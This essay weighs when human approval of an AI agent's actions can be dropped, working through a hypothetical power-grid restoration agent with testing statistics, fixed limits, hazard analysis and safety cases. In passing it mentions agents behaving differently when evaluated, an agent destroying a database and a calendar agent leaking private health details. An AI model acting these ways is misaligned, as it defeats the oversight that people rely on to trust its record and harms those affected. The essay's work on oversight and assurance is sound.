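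Khan and Kumar also measured how far current practice is from their targets, using 45 work sessions with a coding agent. In about 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, the session records showed no check after the last edit. The developer may have tested some of that code outside the agent, which the records wouldn't show. When the agent marked a task complete after editing, the records showed a check beforehand only 42% of the time, compared with the 95% Khan and Kumar propose for level 3. The sessions all came from one developer using one product, so other teams' figures could be very different.

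The proposal's prototype can detect that a check ran but not whether the code passed it, so an agent could score 100% while failing every test. Even if that were fixed, the proposal would still mostly measure whether evidence exists. It also sets no maximum rate of dangerous failures for level 4.

Simpler scales are already in use. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs with three settings: assist, approve and autopilot. At the default setting, the agent always asks before submitting a job. It also works under the user's own identity, so it can't use computers the user isn't allowed to use. The paper's case studies show that these controls work as designed, but don't measure how often the controls prevent mistakes.

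Rare catastrophes are the hardest problem for earned autonomy. An agent that destroys a database on average once in 10,000 commands has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 supervised commands without destroying one. It would probably earn promotion, and automatic demotion would come only after it had destroyed a database. Demotion works well for frequent small errors, which give a warning before they do much damage, but it is little use when the first failure is catastrophic.

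The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. If so, a record collected under supervision could make an agent look safer than it is when working alone, and a longer record wouldn't correct the error.

Jarmak accepts that for some actions an agent can't earn autonomy from a local record, even a perfect one, because the company will never see enough cases. Supporters could reply that the company should make failures less damaging. If the database has backups that the agent can't reach, and staff have practised restoring them, a wrong deletion sets the company back some hours of work, which is a small enough loss to learn from. The case for earned autonomy is persuasive for actions that a company can make reversible. Other actions need either far more realistic testing or a permanent requirement for human approval.

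### Full automation

Some safety systems already leave people out because people react too slowly. A reactor's automatic shutdown doesn't wait for human approval, and the F-16's collision-avoidance system took over from a pilot who had passed out. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In the experiments described earlier, people supervising agents caught only about 40% to 75% of bad proposals. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU relies on human oversight with no evidence that it works.

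That last objection goes too far, since catching half of all bad proposals is much better than catching none. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse also can't make a harmful command worse. The argument for removing the reviewer therefore has to be that approval causes delay, takes people's time, and blocks some good actions.

The invented database agent makes an average of 2.5 harmful proposals in every 10,000. Reviewers who catch 70% of them stop 1.75. If they also refuse 6% of the good proposals, as people did in one of those experiments, they block about 600 useful actions. Ignoring the reviewers' time, approval is worth having only if a harmful command does more than about 340 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Losing a production database is easily that much worse than delaying a clean-up job. Approval isn't worth having for emergency braking, because refusing to brake when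 a child runs into the road is as bad as almost anything the car could do by braking wrongly.

If the agent becomes ten times safer and its reviewers stay the same, the ratio rises to about 3,400. Full automation is therefore a reasonable goal for many actions, including some in critical systems, if the agent's failure rate is known. That rate is easier to establish for a reactor's shutdown system than for a language-model agent.

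The hardest question for full automation is who is accountable for harm. Suppose an agent with full authority deletes a hospital's medication orders and a patient dies. Nobody approved the command, but an administrator gave the agent its permissions months ago, a manager removed the approval step, and a supplier has since changed the model.

Jarmak follows Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), who argue that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. That control requires the power to stop the action, access to the relevant information, working tools, and enough time. No one had all of these when the agent sent the command. But the manager who removed the approval step had time to ask for evidence and the power to refuse, so the hospital can hold the manager responsible for that decision. Similarly, a reactor's owner answers for an automatic shutdown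 system that no operator has to approve.

By the same test, the hurried reviewers described earlier can't fairly be held responsible for what they approve. Jarmak gives organisations the choice of providing what the reviewer lacks or moving the responsibility to someone who already has it. Keeping a powerless reviewer doesn't solve the accountability problem that critics of full automation raise.

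Full automation makes it harder to find out what happened. The guidance on agents describes several agents approving payments together, with logs so fragmented that nobody can tell which agent caused a mistake. A company that removes approval should therefore keep complete logs where the agent can't change them, record the exact model version, and name an owner who can withdraw the agent's permissions at any time. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the owner doesn't fully control what they are responsible for, so the contract should specify who pays when a new version causes harm.

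## A worked decision on removing one human gate

A hypothetical electricity company has a language-model agent in its control room. When a storm brings down a line, the agent proposes which remote-controlled switches to open to isolate the damaged section, and which to close so that neighbouring lines can supply the customers beyond it. An operator approves each of the 2,000 actions the agent proposes a year, and the company wants to know whether it can remove that step.

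Most of the agent's possible mistakes would only leave people without power for longer. The company counts an action as harmful if it could kill someone, for example by sending current into a line that a repair crew is touching, or black out a much larger area. It will tolerate one harmful action in 100 years.

### From 300 years of testing to three

At 2,000 actions a year, one harmful action in 100 years is one in 200,000 actions. By the rule of three, the company needs about 600,000 independent trials without a harmful action to show a rate this low with 95% confidence. At the same pace, that would take about 300 years.

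A fixed limit makes the problem much smaller. Before any switch moves, an ordinary program can calculate the resulting currents and voltages and reject a command that would overload a line. It can also reject any command to power a section where a crew has registered work. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes such a design, in which language-model agents choose only from feasible actions and every plan must pass a deterministic power-flow calculation. Oracle's conventional grid software similarly excludes any switching plan that meets a blocking condition set by the utility.

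Suppose engineers show that the limit stops 99% of the agent's harmful actions. The agent can then propose one harmful action in every 2,000 and still meet the target, so about 6,000 clean trials are enough. Those trials would take three years in operation, or ten hours in simulation with 100 copies of the agent running in parallel, if each trial takes ten minutes.

The engineers also need to test the limit on 299 harmful commands, and it must stop them all. Each result has 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. To raise that joint guarantee to 95%, the company would need about 7,400 trials of the agent and 370 of the limit.

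### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column gives the highest rate of harm that 6,000 clean trials would leave open.

| Change | Harmful actions not excluded | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 years | 6,000 |
| The grader misses one harmful action in five, at random | 1 in 80 years | 7,500 |
| The supplier replaces the model halfway through | 1 in 50 years | 9,000, including 3,000 on the old model |
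| The trials were supervised, the reviewer stopped 70% of harmful commands, and nobody counted them | 1 in 30 years | 20,000 |
| The trials were 1,200 faults run five times each, with a correlation of 0.8 | 1 in 24 years | 25,200 |
| The limit stops only 90% of the errors this agent makes | 1 in 10 years | 60,000 |
| All five | 3.5 a year | Over 1 million |
| No fixed limit | 1 a year | 600,000 |

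The limit affects the required testing most. This ranking depends partly on the sizes chosen for the changes, but the limit also has the largest potential effect. With five runs of each fault, clustering can multiply the required testing by at most five, while a limit that misses all of this agent's errors multiplies it by 100. The grader has little effect here only because its misses are random.

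Engineers would also struggle to test the limit on the errors this agent would actually make. An agent that barely meets the target makes about three harmful proposals in 6,000 trials, far too few to measure a 99% success rate. Engineers can collect more from older versions of the agent and from faults designed to confuse it, but those errors may differ from the agent's own. A better approach is to make some harms impossible whatever the error, as when a crew padlocks a switch open before starting work so that no command can close it.

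### An order of work

The company could reach its decision in eight steps:

1. List the hazards of each kind of action.
2. Sort the actions by how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. Set a tolerable rate of harm for each group.
4. Describe the operational profile, including rare conditions.
5. Run the agent in shadow, which means recording its proposals without carrying them out.
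6. Compare the results with the supervised baseline.
7. Remove the gate for a small share of the work.
8. Restore the gate whenever one of several triggers, chosen before the release, occurs.

Hazards come first because a clean test record is worth little if nobody tested for the right harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, name three ways to fail: addressing the wrong risks, using methods too weak for the risks, and communicating the results badly. Aviation's record suggests the first deserves the most attention. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, modern aircraft accidents have come from safety requirements that didn't address the hazards, and none from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. In the 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not allowed for a fault in a single sensor.

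### Finding the hazards

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze hazards. They study how the parts of a system control one another, so they can find accidents in which every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's four steps. First, engineers list the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they model who or what controls each part and what feedback the controller receives. Then they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they look for the causes.

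A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the action "close a switch to restore power", they might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A hospital stays dark although a neighbouring line could supply it |
| Given when not needed | Current flows into a section where a crew is working |
| Given at the wrong time | The switch closes before the damaged section has been isolated |
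| Kept up for the wrong length of time | A neighbouring line carries the extra load into the evening peak and overheats |

The overheating line is easy to miss because the command is safe at noon, when an operator and the power-flow check would both approve it. Preventing the overheating requires continuing to check the load against the limit after the switch has closed.

The search for causes can also reveal failures that the agent and the limit share. Suppose crews register their work in a database, and the control room copies it every ten minutes. If the agent and the limit both read the copy, neither has a record of a crew that registered after the last update. The limit then misses every resulting error, even though both programs are working correctly. Simulated trials with an up-to-date database would never reveal the problem.

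STPA need not take long. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Barrett and colleagues point out that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply the method to agents that use tools. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting and tells a colleague that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They propose turning such hazards into four kinds of rule, which a program outside the agent would enforce: block an action, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it. For the electricity company, the rules might be:

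- block power to any section with a registered crew
- require the agent to check the switch positions after every action
- allow restoration when the neighbouring line has plenty of spare capacity
- ask an operator to confirm any command to power a line that a caller has reported on the ground

The split depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether it could be undone. An operator can usually restore power within minutes if the agent opens the wrong switch, but someone may die at once if it powers a fallen line. The company can therefore remove most of its approvals while keeping the ones that protect lives.

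### Setting the rate and the profile

The target of one harmful action in 100 years has to cover every cause, including attacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar target between causes, for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The paper allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months and assigns half of it to human malice. If the electricity company did the same, the target for the agent's own errors would be one harmful action in 200 years, and the agent would need 12,000 clean trials instead of 6,000.

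If 100 similar companies installed the agent and each met its target exactly, together they would average one harmful action a year. A regulator might therefore reasonably set a stricter target than any single company would choose.

The company can start building the operational profile from its past faults, but the network keeps changing. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* describes how power sources inside the local network, such as rooftop solar panels, have made isolating faults much more complicated than when all the power came from one substation. Faults also cluster during storms. If one stormy night involves 200 switching actions, they aren't 200 independent trials, because they share the same weather, tired staff and failing radio links. The company should therefore count storms as well as actions.

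### Running in shadow

Shadow operation tests the agent on real faults without putting anyone at risk. For each fault, the agent proposes an action, the operator acts without seeing the proposal, and a log records both. An expert then judges the cases where they differ, without knowing which choice was the agent's. The expert should also check some cases where they agree, since both could be wrong.

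One network would need three years to produce 6,000 proposals. Five networks together could produce that many in about seven months, if their profiles are similar.

Like a supervised record, a shadow record can't show how the agent would have finished a task after the operator chose a different action. A simulator has to continue the task from that point and predict whether the agent's unexecuted proposal would have caused harm, so any flaw in the simulator affects the grading.

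### What the gate is worth

If a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful commands that get past the limit, keeping the gate reduces the highest expected rate from one harmful action in 100 years to one in about 330. Removing the gate therefore adds at most one harmful action in about 140 years. The reviewer may catch fewer than 70% if the control-room screen shows the same outdated crew records that the limit uses.

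Suppose 1,000 actions a year restore power, and waiting for approval delays each by three minutes for 500 customers. The gate adds 1.5 million customer-minutes of outage a year. Over 140 years, that is 210 million customer-minutes, equivalent to one household going without power for about 400 years. Whether avoiding that much inconvenience justifies one more potentially fatal mistake is a value judgement that the company should make openly, probably with its regulator. The answer would be easier if the delays also endangered people, such as patients who use breathing machines at home.

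The comparison should also include ordinary software, because utilities already automate this job without language models. T&D World describes restoration software at Alabama Power that can recommend switching plans or carry them out automatically. If such software can handle nine faults in ten, the agent's benefit is limited to the remaining tenth. These are probably the unusual faults, with contradictory sensor readings and messages from the public, and therefore the hardest to test.

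### Release and triggers

Oracle's grid software already lets a utility remove the gate one piece at a time, by setting automatic switching separately for each feeder, a line that carries power out from a substation. In manual mode, the software produces a plan that an operator must review before it is carried out, which Oracle calls "useful for building confidence in the solution". In automatic mode, the software carries out its best plan unless a blocking condition exists.

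The company might start with feeders that account for 5% of its switching actions, or 100 a year. A first year without failures would be weak statistical evidence, since it would exclude only failure rates above 3%. This first stage is meant to reveal unexpected problems that the shadow run couldn't show, such as a switch that reports "closed" before it has finished moving. The company should then add feeders only as fast as its record justifies, and add those that supply hospitals late in the process.

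A harmful action that happens once in 100 years is too rare to serve as a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "safety performance indicators", measurements of smaller problems that suggest a larger claim may be wrong. For a driverless car, one indicator might be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. If one car does so too often, it may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does, the safety case may be wrong.

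The electricity company could count the harmful commands that the limit blocks. An agent that just meets the target would produce about one a year across the whole network, with a 2% chance of four or more in a year. During the first release, with 100 actions a year, the chance of even one would be 5%. The company could therefore restore the gate after one blocked harmful command in the first year, or after four in a year at full scale. An expert should confirm that each command was harmful, because the limit may also block good ones.

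Some triggers shouldn't wait for a count:

- any harmful action that gets through
- a new model version, tool or permission
- a storm or network layout outside the tested profile
- a planted harmful command that the limit or the grader misses

In the robot maker's case, Barrett and colleagues require that after any change to its model, surrounding software or permissions, the agent goes back to only proposing changes until it passes its tests again. They also call for a drill in which someone sets off a real alarm and measures how long the agent takes to stop.

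The electricity company's drill should include the operators. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016) studied grid operators working with automated switching in Vermont, and describes the risk that operators come to believe the machine is in control, pay less attention to odd data and alarms, and react slowly to danger. If the gate is restored in the middle of a storm, such operators could suddenly face 200 decisions in a night. The company may do better to fall back on conventional software first, and ask people to approve only what that software can't handle.

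### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The company now has a hazard analysis, test results, shadow records and a list of triggers. A safety case connects them to the decision. It starts with a claim, uses an argument to break it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Engineers also record "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if true.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim name the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions and the limits of the system's authority. Here the claim might be "Version 4 of the agent, restoring power on these 40 feeders with these permissions and this fixed limit, will cause harm no more than once in 100 years." The argument for this claim could have four parts.

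| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes harm at most once in 2,000 actions | 6,000 different faults without a harmful proposal | Most of the faults came from a few storms |
| The limit stops 99% of harmful proposals | 299 harmful commands, all stopped | The agent's own errors are of another kind |
| The agent and the limit don't share a cause of failure | STPA, and a separate live source of crew locations | Both sources use the same radio link |
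| The evidence describes the agent now in service | A record of every version and permission | The supplier changes the model without notice |

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim that people draw from it. The company recorded no harmful proposals in 6,000 trials. It wants to conclude that the agent will rarely propose harm next year, but that conclusion also depends on realistic trials, a reliable grader and an unchanged agent. A safety case states these assumptions so that someone can challenge them. In a finished case, engineers must either answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

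People who want a system approved tend to notice the evidence in its favour. One remedy is to have a separate team write a counter-case, arguing that the evidence doesn't justify deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers wrote three counter-cases to a Google DeepMind AI safety case. In one, they argued that testing a model's behaviour without understanding how it works inside can't provide enough assurance for a decision with very serious consequences. The same criticism applies to the electricity company's 6,000 trials, which is another reason to put more weight on the fixed limit.

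A safety case can also show that it is too early to decide whether to deploy an agent. Barrett and colleagues list 18 doubts about their robot maker's case, and the evidence for its new oversight controls doesn't exist yet. They instead ask whether to pay for more work on the controls.

### The objection of false precision

These calculations can look more scientific than they are. Somebody chose the figure of one harmful action in 100 years, the correlation of 0.8 came from tests of other agents, and the 99% depends on which harmful commands the engineers thought of. A manager who wanted to remove the gate could adjust each figure slightly until the calculation supported removing it. Even careful authors can leave a number unsupported. One of the 18 doubts about the robot maker's case is that it doesn't show how its 1 in 10,000 target was derived.

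The objection is right about any decision that depends on a single figure, but leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the guesses. Someone who says the agent "has proved itself" after 100 good actions also assumes a tolerable rate and a reliable grader, without stating either. The arithmetic is most useful for rejecting weak evidence. Even if every assumption favours the electricity company, it needs 6,000 clean trials, so no reasonable adjustment could make 100 enough.

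If all five assumptions are in doubt, the company's 6,000 trials are consistent with anything from less than one harmful action in 100 years to 3.5 a year. This range is far too wide to justify removing the gate, but the table shows how to narrow it. The company should first base the limit on its own live crew data, then test 6,000 different faults instead of repeating 1,200, and get the supplier to freeze the model version.

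For the worst hazards, safety is better not left to a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. The padlocked switch has the same advantage.

If the new evidence is good, the company can let the agent restore power without approval on feeders with spare capacity and no registered crew. An operator should still approve any command to power a line that may be on the ground.

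### Two other gates

The same procedure leads to very different decisions for other actions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether recovery is possible.

Suppose an agent restarts any of several identical web servers that stops responding. The main hazard is restarting a server while the others are down, which would take the website offline for a few minutes. One such mistake in 1,000 restarts is tolerable, which at 50 restarts a day means a brief outage every 20 days. A simple program can block any restart unless another server is working. If engineers show that this program stops 90% of the agent's mistakes, which takes about 30 tests, the agent needs only 300 clean trials, or six days in shadow mode. Monitoring would reveal a bad decision within minutes, and the company could restore the gate the same day, so it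 should remove the gate.

Now suppose the agent could override a chemical plant's emergency shutdown when it judges that the alarm is false. A wrong override could release toxic gas, which nobody could reverse. If the shutdown system acts twice a year and the owner tolerates one wrong override in 100,000 years, the agent can wrongly override at most one shutdown in 200,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take 600,000 trials without an error, or 300,000 years of real shutdowns. Simulation is little help, because the agent would be most likely to go wrong in situations that the plant's engineers hadn't foreseen, and so hadn't simulated.

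The electricity company reduced its 600,000 trials to 6,000 by adding a fixed limit. The plant can't do this because its fixed limit is the shutdown system, which the override turns off. Even with a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong overrides, the plant would still need to run 180,000 trials. Delay doesn't add danger, since the plant is already stopping and waiting only reduces production. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for excluding agents altogether, and this is one of them. The owner should not let the agent override the shutdown, even with a person's approval.
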